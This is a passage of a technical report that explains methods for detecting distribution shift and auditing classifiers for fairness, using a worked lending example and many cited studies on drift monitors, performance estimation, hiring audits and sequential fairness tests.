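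This result was certain in advance because none of the measures uses outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the method. The unaltered data show a more practical problem, since all four measures exceeded their alarm thresholds every year from 2012 to 2018. A lender would have had seven years of alarms without learning whether the model's errors had increased. Solozobov recommends periodic audits with true outcomes to detect what these measures miss.

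### What the covariate shift assumption allows

If the lender assumes covariate shift, only the first explanation remains, and the lender can estimate the new error rate by applying importance weights to the old errors. Of 1,000 labelled source cases, 200 are from group B. The model made 8 errors on the 160 with the common profile and 10 on the 40 with the rare one. With group B's earlier weights of 0.625 and 2.5, these count as 5 and 25 errors, so the group's estimated error rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. Group A's is still 7%, so the estimated gap is 8 percentage points.

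The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on 40 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 15 points, so the lender could not rule out that the gap was still 2 points. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the software fault were the real cause, the lender would get the same 15% estimate for group B and the same interval, but the true rate would be 36%.

#### When the data are faulty

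*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mistake with a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, users became less active. In another, the software failed to match half of the users to their activity records and entered zeros for them. Recorded activity fell in both scenarios, but users became more likely to leave only in the first.

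They compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted leavers who leave with the share of leavers the model identifies. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. They used optimal transport to pair new records with old ones and reuse the old outcomes, which assumes that only the way the data were recorded changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

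| What changed | Assuming the score stayed the same | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held. Otherwise, it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues propose using the software's logs to identify which data are faulty. Engineers then introduce the same fault into old cases with known outcomes, reweight those cases for any change in the population, and measure the model's errors. If the lender erased the credit histories of 37.5% of group B's common-profile source cases and reran the model, it would get the correct 36%. Treating data faults and population changes separately generally improved the estimates on real datasets with simulated faults. The approach can reproduce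 only faults that the logs record.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers report a confidence, the estimated probability that a prediction is right. Under covariate shift, if this probability is correct for every input, the average confidence on new cases equals the expected accuracy. If a lender's model reported 95% confidence for the common profile and 75% for the rare one, its average confidence for group B after the campaign would be 85%, which matches the 15% error rate.

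A model can be calibrated on the source data without meeting that condition. A model that gave every applicant 92.6% confidence would be right 92.6% of the time on the source data, but it would still give 92.6% for group B after the campaign. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on source data often give unreliable confidence after covariate shift.

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, finds the confidence threshold below which the share of source cases equals the source error rate. The share of new cases below that threshold is the estimate of the new error rate. The method doesn't need the confidences to be correct. In their experiments, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but it did poorly on subpopulations missing from the training data.

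The method can be inaccurate even when covariate shift is the only change. Suppose the lender's model is always less confident about the rare profile, with some variation between applicants. The source error rate is 7.4%, so the least confident 7.4% of source cases must fall below the threshold. These cases make up 62% of the applicants with the rare profile. If the confidences within each profile keep the same spread after the campaign, 31% of group B falls below the threshold, twice the true error rate. Setting the threshold with only group B's source cases would give an estimate of 22.5%, which is still too high.

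Correcting every confidence score in the same way can also hide differences between classes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Lowering all the scores can make the performance estimate correct on average, but makes it even worse for the rare class.

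The MOVAL tool fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for segmentation (outlining objects in images). The classes are outcomes, such as diagnoses, so these figures do not show how well MOVAL would estimate gaps between demographic groups. MOVAL also relies on the corrections from the source data remaining valid for the target data.

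### Testing whether other models would disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, take a different approach. Their test, Detectron, looks for new cases where the training data do not settle what the prediction should be. It assumes covariate shift and works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed model to do well on the original training data but to contradict the deployed model on a small set of new cases. The weights in training are so small that contradicting it on all the new cases counts for less than getting one more training case right.
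2. Train up to four more classifiers, each aimed at the new cases on which the earlier ones still agree with the deployed model.
3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with unused source cases instead of new ones, to see how much disagreement is normal.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new cases exceeds 95% of those results.

The table shows the detection rates for three real shifts, using a version that measures the uncertainty of the classifiers' combined predictions. The best result from any earlier method is in brackets.

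| Shift | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different health systems | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| A later re-creation of the CIFAR-10 pictures | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |

With ten cases, KS tests on the model's scores detected these shifts only 7% to 16% of the time. These tests were the best method in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison. All three shifts reduced accuracy, so the detection rates do not show whether Detectron also raises alarms for harmless shifts.

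Detectron would probably miss the campaign's effect on group B. Although the profile was rare, it appeared often enough in the source data to determine the model's prediction for it, so no new classifier could predict differently and still perform well on the training data. The extra errors come from applicants whose outcomes are hard to predict, and the test is not designed to identify such applicants.

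It can also fail if the model is too simple. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, any other line that fits well between 0 and 1 gives nearly the same wrong answer at 2. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that harmful shifts can go undetected when the type of model is restricted.

Ginsberg and colleagues also describe an ethical problem. When they trained a model only on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, their test, Detectron, quickly raised an alarm for people who were not light-skinned. If a hospital responded to such an alarm by not using a model, its patients could get worse care than patients elsewhere. They therefore say the test does not excuse failing to collect more diverse data.

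The repeated training makes Detectron slower than simpler tests. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) approaches the same task with a model that generates neural network weights, and reports better detection than the closest comparable method.

### Monitoring the reasons for predictions

Feature attributions divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. For a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution of input j is:

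attribution = aⱼ × (xⱼ − μⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the input's coefficient and μⱼ its average. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing the distribution of attributions between old and new data. An input the model ignores has zero attribution, so changes in it do not trigger an alarm.

Attributions can also reveal changes in the relationships between inputs. In a simulation with 50,000 cases in each dataset, two unrelated inputs became slightly correlated. KS tests on each input detected no significant change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, but the same tests on the attributions gave p-values far below any usual threshold. As with other drift tests, an alarm does not mean the predictions are worse.

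Mougan and colleagues also report detecting concept shift, but in that example they compare two models, the second trained on the new outcomes. A single deployed model's attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they can't distinguish between the lender's four explanations.

The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses the same idea to compare groups. A classifier predicts each person's group from the attributions, and success suggests that the model treats the groups differently. For example, a lender might approve equal shares of two groups but refuse one mainly for low income and the other mainly for short credit histories. This check is stricter than demographic parity because attributions add up to the prediction (apart from a constant), so if the groups have the same distribution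 of attributions, they also have the same distribution of predictions. The check does not measure whether the predictions are right.

### Using outcomes as they arrive

Other monitors do use outcomes, and are designed to identify what kind of change has occurred. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares each new prediction error with earlier ones. The p-value of a new case is the share of earlier cases with larger errors. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

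WATCH then places imaginary bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. A bet on small values multiplies the money by 1.4 if the p-value is 0.1, and by 0.6 if it is 0.9. When nothing has changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting amount. Setting the alarm at that level therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

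WATCH reweights the earlier cases to resemble the new ones, so that mild covariate shift does not raise an alarm. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the diagnosis is concept shift, and if both do, the diagnosis is covariate shift too extreme for reweighting. This rule can fail when both kinds of shift happen at once. The campaign and the recession together could set off both monitors, and the lender would then blame only the campaign.

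On three datasets, WATCH detected concept shift after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks errors directly with a similar guarantee against false alarms. Under a looser guarantee, WATCH was faster on two datasets and about as fast on the third. The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption that its general theorem needs. Prinster and colleagues have corrected this, and the assumption always holds in the covariate shift setting they tested.

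Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, trains two classifiers to tell recent cases from old ones. One sees only the inputs, while the other also sees the outcomes. If outcomes make the cases easier to tell apart, P(Y|X) has changed. In terms of information, with Z marking a case as old or recent:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first term on the right measures the change in inputs, and the second measures concept shift. When old and recent inputs barely overlap, the monitor reports that it cannot compare them.

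In 40 runs on artificial data, Oda's monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the type of change correctly. It needed 500 to 1,650 cases to do so. Oda's reimplementation of WATCH needed only 34 to 51 cases to detect one strong change, but missed 60% of the changes of a weaker kind. On real recordings of insects, every change Oda's monitor detected was a mixture of covariate and concept shift.

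Knowing the type of shift can prevent unnecessary labeling. Retraining with 2,000 new labels raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6% after a pure covariate shift, but from 60.4% to 86.2% after one of the concept shifts.

However, neither monitor can detect concept shift before outcomes arrive. When Oda delayed the outcomes by 1,000 cases, detection came 2,300 cases after the change instead of 1,300. A lender that waits two years for outcomes would detect the shift at least two years late.

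### When only approved applicants have outcomes

Waiting for the true outcomes may not be enough either, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This selective labels problem also affects the Lending Club data, which contain only accepted loans.

If the lender approves only the common profile, it sees a 5% default rate in both groups and therefore no gap, although the true gap after the campaign is 8 points. Reweighting can't correct this because it requires overlap, and no applicant with the rare profile got a loan.

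Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to evaluate a model when outcomes are selective and the inputs also shift. They make four assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded inputs, those with known outcomes are typical of the rest.
- The change from source to target is a covariate shift.
- Everyone in the source had some chance of having their outcome recorded.
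- No kind of input is vastly more common in the target than in the source.

The expected loss in the target is then an average over the source population:

target loss = average of [P_target(x) / P_source(x)] × [D / π(x)] × loss

D is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the chance that it is known for input x. The first factor is the usual importance weight. The second lets each known outcome also represent similar people whose outcomes are missing.

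Suppose the lender had given loans to a random 10% of the source applicants it would normally refuse. Out of 1,000 source applicants, it would know the outcomes of 880 with the common profile, with 44 errors among them, and 12 with the rare profile, with about 3 errors. The unweighted error rate is 5.3%. Dividing by π(x), which is 0.1 for the rare profile, turns the 3 errors into 30. After the campaign, the importance weights for all applicants are 0.93 for the common profile and 1.5 for the rare one. Applying them gives 41 + 45 = 86 errors per 1,000 applicants, which is the correct rate of 8.6%, but more than half of that estimate comes from the 12 applicants with the rare profile.

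Ulichney and Coston reduce the influence of such extreme weights by combining the formula with a second model that predicts the loss for each input. They tested this method on intensive care records, using one American hospital as the source and three others as targets. In tests with real patients but simulated outcomes, it was less biased in all three targets than methods that correct for only one of the two problems.

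The study also used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For one marker of heart failure, estimates that ignored the shift were much more optimistic than the combined method's estimates for two hospitals. Untested patients have no results, so this comparison can't show which estimate was right.

Neither of the first two assumptions can be tested with these data. In simulations, every method became more biased as an unrecorded factor more strongly influenced both selection and outcomes, or as P(Y|X) changed more. For example, if loan officers had approved people partly on an impression they did not write down, approved applicants would differ from refused applicants with the same records.

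### What a few fresh outcomes add

The lender's four explanations imply different repayment rates among recent group B applicants with the same recorded profile.

| What happened | Common profile repays | Rare profile repays |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 95% | 25% |
| Campaign and recession | 80% | 25% |
| Label shift | 75% | 5% |
| Software fault | 95% | 67% |

A small random sample from each profile can rule out some of the possible explanations. Suppose the lender gives loans to 20 applicants it would normally refuse and infers a fault if at least ten repay. It would detect the fault 96% of the time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm if the campaign were the only change. If it also followed 50 approved applicants and treated six or more defaults as a sign of recession, it would detect the recession 95% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm.

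These tests cost money, since about 15 of the 20 extra loans would default if the campaign were the only change. The lender also has to choose applicants at random within each profile, because choosing those who look most promising to staff would make the model's refusals seem worse than they are.

Seventy outcomes are enough to distinguish between explanations this different, but they give only a rough estimate of the error rate. Weighting the two samples by the profiles' shares gives an estimate for group B with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. To estimate a 15% error rate to within 3 points, the lender would need about 540 outcomes from randomly chosen group B applicants, including the half it would normally refuse.

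## What can a fairness audit establish?

Suppose the lender learns the outcomes of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, including some it would normally have refused, and an auditor uses them to compare the model's error rates between the two groups. The auditor first has to choose which decision, people, outcome, groups and measure to use. Any of these choices can change the result even if the model stays the same. The sample size also limits how certain the result can be.

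### The decision and the people it covers

The lender's model produces a score, a cut-off turns the score into a recommendation, and a loan officer may overrule the recommendation. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes testing a hiring tool from testing the results of the whole hiring process. A tool might recommend half of each group, and staff might then turn down a fifth of the recommended people from one group only. The final selection rates would be 50% and 40%, but an audit of the tool alone would show no gap.

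The choice of population can also hide a gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. They cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the company's models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, the rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for White applicants, is therefore 0.90. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators look for discrimination when the ratio falls below 0.8.

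Examining each position separately gave a different result. Here "adverse impact" means an impact ratio below 0.8 that is statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio across all positions | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Tested positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
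| Extra recommendations if those positions had selected the group at the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Bana explains how an average can hide unequal selection rates within individual jobs. A model might favour one group for warehouse jobs and another for finance jobs. Suppose it selects 60% of the first group and 40% of the second for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If each group submits equal numbers of applications for the two types of job, both groups have an overall selection rate of 50%, but the impact ratio for each job is only 0.67.

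Pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from each model before clients use it. The remaining disparities may arise because real applicants differ from the people in the data used for that adjustment, but Bommasani and colleagues did not test this. They also had no measure of who would have done a job well, so they could compare selection rates but not error rates. Their results cover a single vendor. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

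### The outcome

A fairness audit that compares predictions with the wrong outcome can judge a model accurate and miss the harm it does. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their illness, and health systems spent less on Black patients because those patients had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

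A standard audit that compares a model's error across groups could miss unequal treatment. Suppose equally ill patients cost $8,000 a year in one group and $6,000 in another, and a model predicts both figures exactly. Its error is zero in both groups, but if a hospital offers help to everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, only the first group gets it.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which greatly reduced the bias.

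Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to document who chose the objective, what alternatives those people considered, and why the recorded outcome represents the real goal. The lender's auditor could ask whether default fairly measures creditworthiness. If the lender charged some borrowers higher interest in the past, their defaults partly reflect those charges.

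### The groups

Auditors often don't know who belongs to which group. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues used only self-reported race and excluded positions where too few applicants had reported it. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because the count leaves out affected applicants and positions.

Missing data can also distort the measured gap when some people are less willing to report their group. After the campaign, half of group B's applicants have the rare profile. Suppose 60% of those with the common profile state their group, but only 20% of those with the rare one do. Of 200 applicants from group B, the auditor would identify 60 with the common profile and 20 with the rare one, with about 8 errors among them. The group's error rate would appear to be 10% instead of 15%. If reporting in group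 A were unrelated to profile, the measured gap would be 3 points instead of 8.

An alternative is to guess each person's group from a proxy, such as a surname or address. Suppose a proxy identifies 160 of the 200 people in group B, misses the other 40, and wrongly places 40 of the 800 people in group A in group B. If these mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, they shrink the gap by a predictable amount:

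measured gap = true gap × (share of assigned B who are in B + share of assigned A who are in A − 1)

Here the measured gap is 8 × (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 6 points. An auditor who knew the proxy's accuracy could divide the measured gap by 0.75 to recover the true gap. This correction fails if the proxy tends to miss people with a particular profile.

| Members of group B whom the proxy misses | Measured gap (points) |
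|---|---|
| A random 40 | 6.0 |
| 40 with the rare profile | 3.5 |
| 40 with the common profile | 8.5 |

Knowing everyone's group still leaves the choice of which groups to compare. Harm may affect only a combination, such as older women in one region, and searching through many combinations raises the risk of finding a gap by chance. Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, analyse Bias Scan, a method that looks for the subgroup whose outcomes differ most from a model's predicted probabilities. They derive a score threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there are M distinct profiles in a large dataset:

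threshold ≈ 0.202 × M + 0.86 × √M

With 100 profiles, the alarm threshold is about 29, compared with about 1.4 for one group chosen in advance. Suppose a model gives each of 200 applicants an 80% chance of repaying. A repayment rate of 75% would be low enough to raise an alarm if the auditor had chosen this group in advance, but the rate would have to be about 56% if the auditor had found the group by searching. The formula is conservative, so a practical search might detect somewhat smaller problems.

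### The measure

A model can pass on one fairness measure and fail badly on another. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained a model on the Adult income data to select men and women at similar rates. Its selection rates for the two groups differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but its true positive rates differed by 32 points.

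The result of even a single fairness measure can depend on the cut-off used. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calculated impact ratios from a language model's ratings of job candidates. Lowering the cut-off from the highest level to 4 reversed the racial difference, so that White candidates did better. At a cut-off of 3, there was almost no difference by race or gender. According to the study, the ratios alone could not show whether the differences came from biased ratings or from differences between the groups of applicants.

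### What the auditor can see

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) says that an auditor must at least be able to submit inputs to a model and observe its outputs. Fuller access can include the model's parameters and source code, the training data, and records of how an organisation uses the system.

Suppose the auditor can only send the lender's model invented applications. Two applications that differ only in group membership would get the same decision, because the model's decisions depend only on the profile. Such tests would establish that the model does not use group membership directly. But after the campaign, the lender approves 90% of group A and 50% of group B, and the auditor could find that gap only by learning who actually applies.

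Obermeyer and colleagues note that outsiders can document disparities but struggle to explain them without greater access to the algorithm. In their own study, they could trace the bias to its cause because they had detailed data on a working system.

An auditor with access to the models can also run experiments that records alone don't allow. Of pymetrics applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, more than independent decisions would produce. To learn whether applying elsewhere could have helped, Bommasani and colleagues had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Comparing group averages would not have shown either result.

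### How precise is an audit of 1,000 applicants?

The lender's sample contains 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. For error rates e_A and e_B, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √[e_A × (1 − e_A)/n_A + e_B × (1 − e_B)/n_B]

Suppose the lender also had an audit of the same size from before the campaign, and the error rates in both samples happened to match the true rates exactly.

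| | Estimate (points) | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before the campaign | 2 | ±4.3 | −2.3 to 6.3 |
| Gap after the campaign | 8 | ±5.3 | 2.7 to 13.3 |
| Change in the gap | 6 | ±6.8 | −0.8 to 12.8 |

Although only the later audit establishes a gap, the two audits together do not establish that the gap changed, or that the campaign created or widened it. The margin of error for the estimated change combines the uncertainty of both audits, and the resulting interval includes zero. With samples of this size, the lender would detect the real 6-point change only about 41% of the time.

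Because group B is so small, it contributes nearly 90% of the variance in the later audit. If the auditor instead sampled 500 applicants from each group, the later gap would be 8 ± 3.8 points and the change 6 ± 5.1, with no more outcomes needed. The chance of detecting the change would rise to about 63%. With the original 80/20 split, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 2,600 applicants in each audit.

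These margins account only for sampling error, not for wrong group labels or a badly chosen outcome. They apply to applicants from one period, not to later ones.

### Auditing one case at a time

An auditor could check outcomes as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough, instead of waiting for a fixed sample. But repeating an ordinary test this way produces too many false alarms. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, found false alarm rates above 50% in some experiments when they kept testing without a correction.

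Their solution uses imaginary bets, as WATCH does for detecting shift. They compare the groups' average predictions, but the same method works for errors if the auditor counts a mistake as 1 and a correct prediction as 0. In each round, the auditor takes one applicant from each group and updates an imaginary sum of money that starts at 1:

new sum = old sum × [1 + λ × (error in B − error in A)]

The stake λ may depend on the results of earlier rounds but not on those of the current round. At a stake of 0.4, a mistake on only the group B applicant multiplies the sum by 1.4, and a mistake on only the group A applicant multiplies it by 0.6. If the error rates are equal, the sum has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can check it after every round and report a gap if it reaches 20.

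With error rates of 15% and 7%, a stake of 0.4 is close to the best choice, and the sum would typically reach 20 after about 180 pairs. Group B makes up a fifth of applicants, so collecting that many pairs would take about 900 applicants. A real auditor would usually need longer because they wouldn't know the best stake in advance.

Stopping early does not solve the problem of establishing a change. The original 2-point gap would also make the sum grow, so an alarm could reflect that gap alone. Chugg and colleagues allow for a tolerance, so that only a gap above a chosen size counts. The number of cases needed then grows roughly in proportion to:

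1/(true gap − tolerance)²

With a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm would be evidence that the gap had exceeded its original size. But the 8-point gap is only 3 points above the tolerance, so the lender would need about 1,600 pairs, or 8,000 applicants, to detect it.

Chugg and colleagues' test remains valid when the model or population changes during the audit. It will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but may miss one that soon closes. The test can also use data collected for another purpose if the auditor knows how likely each kind of person was to enter the data. Importance weights can then correct for the selection, though the test takes longer.

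Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a sequential test that can end in a pass as well as a failure. It compares how well the data fit a gap below the tolerance and a gap above it. If the difference in fit is still too small when the cases run out, the result is inconclusive. The table shows the average number of cases for three audits of gaps between men and women, with a tolerance of 5 points and a limit of 4,000 cases. Logits are the raw values that a model converts into scores.

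| True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points in selection rates | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| 9.2 points in selection rates | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| 7.5 points in true positive rates | 2,751, usually inconclusive | 2,757, usually inconclusive | 2,512, usually inconclusive |

Audits of selection rates needed many fewer cases with more detailed outputs, but the audit of true positive rates remained unresolved. With scores or logits, the auditor also compares the groups' average outputs instead of their decisions, and those averages can be equal even when decisions differ. The test also lacks Chugg and colleagues' guarantee against false alarms. It wrongly failed one model in 2 of 20 runs, although that model's gap in true positive rates was below 1 point.

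### Explaining a gap

Once an audit has found a gap, the auditor can ask how much of it comes from differences in the groups' inputs. In the lender's later audit, the model made 5 errors on the 100 group B applicants with the common profile and 25 on the 100 with the rare one. Reweighting group B to match group A's mix of 90% common and 10% rare multiplies these errors by 1.8 and 0.2, giving 9 + 5 = 14 errors per 200 applicants, or 7%, the same as group A's rate.

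The mix of profiles again explains the whole gap, but the gap can still be harmful. The model is wrong about 15% of group B, and five out of six of those mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid. Better information about irregular incomes might prevent some of these mistakes. The difference in profiles may also reflect earlier discrimination, for example if banks were less willing to give people in group B a first loan.

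After reweighting, the estimated remaining gap is 0 ± 4.3 points, so the audit cannot rule out a moderate difference between applicants with the same profile.

Pfohl and colleagues show that matching the inputs is not always the right comparison. If the groups differ only in how often the outcome occurs, as in label shift, an auditor has to match the outcomes instead to remove the gap for a model that ignores group membership. A gap that remains with either kind of matching points to a more complicated difference between the groups.

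If the groups' inputs barely overlap, a population reweighted to resemble one group consists almost entirely of that group. Their results will agree whatever caused the gap between the groups, so the agreement is not evidence of the cause.

#### Explaining a change

To explain why errors have increased over time or between places, an auditor can separate changes in inputs from concept shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced the shared-population method that Liu and colleagues later used. Cai and colleagues tested it on models that predict whether people have a job, and chose a remedy to fit each diagnosis.

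| Change | Main diagnosis | Remedy | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia to Maryland, with education missing from the inputs | Concept shift | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| From people aged 25 or under to the general population | Inputs absent from the source | Collect data on older people | 66% to 73% |
| From data with too many young people to the general population | Known inputs becoming more common | Reweight the source data | 69% to 80% |

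The researchers had constructed these shifts and knew the correct diagnoses, so real cases may be less clear. The results also concern overall accuracy, so an auditor studying a gap between groups would have to apply the method to each group, using outcomes from both periods.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a change among its possible causes with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a result among several contributors. It averages the effect of each cause over every order in which the causes could occur. In the earlier case of a campaign combined with a recession that raises the rare profile's error rate to 30%, group B's error rate would be:

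| | No recession | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 9% | 10% |
| Campaign | 15% | 17.5% |

The campaign adds 6 points if it is counted first and 7.5 if it is counted after the recession, so its share is the average, 6.75 points. The recession's share is the average of 1 and 2.5, or 1.75 points. The simpler split used earlier gives the campaign 6 points and the recession 2.5, because it always counts the change in inputs first. Both splits add up to 8.5 points.

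This method requires the auditor to know which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model's performance changes by the same amount in two situations. In one, the outcome causes the input, and the outcome's average has shifted. In the other, the input is the cause, and its average has shifted. The correct explanation for the change differs between the two, and an auditor generally cannot tell from data alone which variable is the cause.

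The lender's two audits are too small for any of these methods to separate the causes reliably. The audit before the campaign includes only 40 group B applicants with the rare profile, and the audit after it includes only 100. Even if the measured error rate for each profile stayed the same, the estimated effect of concept shift on group B's error rate would be 0 ± 8.4 points. The recession's effect in the simpler split, 2.5 points, is well within that margin. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 11,000 applicants in each audit.

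## How long does an audit's finding hold, and what do the rules require?

The lender's later audit found an 8-point gap in error rates between the groups. That figure applies to one version of the model, one population of applicants and one period, any of which can change without the others.

| What changes after the audit | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 15% | 8 |
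| Population: the campaign ends, and the rare profile's share of group B returns to 20% | 7% | 9% | 2 |
| Period: a recession raises defaults in the common profile from 5% to 20% | 20.5% | 22.5% | 2 |
| Model: a new version approves everyone | 12% | 40% | 28 |

The recession and the end of the campaign each cut the gap to 2 points, but the recession does so by adding more errors in group A than in group B.

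The lender can check whether the model has changed by keeping a set of old applications and running them through it again. Since the inputs are the same, any difference in the decisions means the model has changed. Drift tests can show a change in the population, but the recession's effect would appear only in new outcomes.

### When the owner may update the model

Audits can take months, and a model's owner may want to replace it in the meantime. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask how much data an auditor needs to identify in advance which replacements would leave the demographic parity gap unchanged.

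The auditor does not know what type of model is in use. The owner provides a sample of cases labelled with the model's decisions and describes the set of models it might switch to, such as random forests of a certain size. In a weak audit, the auditor has to find one model in that set with the same gap as the current one, and in a strong audit, the auditor has to find all of them. Because the labels are decisions and not true outcomes, a lender would not have to wait to see whether borrowers repay.

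If the set contains N models, a weak audit needs at most this many cases from each group:

cases per group = (18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ)

The tolerated error in the gap is ε, and the tolerated chance that the audit fails is δ. The formula includes N because the sample must give an accurate gap for every candidate at once. The proof requires each estimated gap to be within ε/3 of the true gap, which holds if each group's estimated selection rate is within ε/6 of its true rate. The chance of a larger error in a group's rate shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Adding up that chance over both groups and all N candidates gives the formula.

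With a tolerated error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a worst-case requirement of about 36,500 cases per group for one candidate, 86,000 for a thousand and 136,000 for a million. An auditor could measure the gap of a single known model to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, from about 770 cases per group. The lender would therefore usually do better to choose its replacement first and have the auditor test that model. Advance approval is mainly useful to an owner that cannot wait for another audit.

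Many sets of models are infinite, since a linear model's coefficients can take any value. For these, Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension (SP stands for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity). It measures how many different ways the models in the set can treat members of the two groups. For example, there are eight ways to accept or reject three people, two from one group and one from the other, but Ajarra and Basu count only five that differ in how they treat the groups. The number of cases an auditor needs grows at least in proportion to:

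SP dimension / ε²

Halving the tolerated error requires at least four times as many cases. If the models are flexible enough to produce every pattern of decisions on samples of any size, no amount of data is enough.

One supporting result is too general. It states that the largest sample for which a set of models can produce every pattern of decisions must include both groups. The proof assumes that some model in the set can always change its decision about a person in one group without changing any decision in the other. That assumption fails, for example, if every model in the set rejects everyone in group B.

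In their experiments, Ajarra and Basu started with a logistic regression and considered replacing it with a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on a set of student records. They also report that the error stayed below 0.5 points, which does not fit those figures.

The guarantee covers only the population that supplied the sample. Suppose that before the campaign the lender considers replacing its current rule with a postcode model, which approves 90% of group A and 80% of group B regardless of profile. The current rule has the same 10-point gap, so the auditor would accept the replacement. If the campaign then changed group B's profiles but not its postcodes, the gap would grow to 40 points under the current rule and stay at 10 under the postcode model.

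### The same model name a year later

When an organisation pays for access to a language model, the provider decides when to change it. Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how this affects an audit. The study gave language models a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then asked them whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each run tested 216 founder profiles 25 times each.

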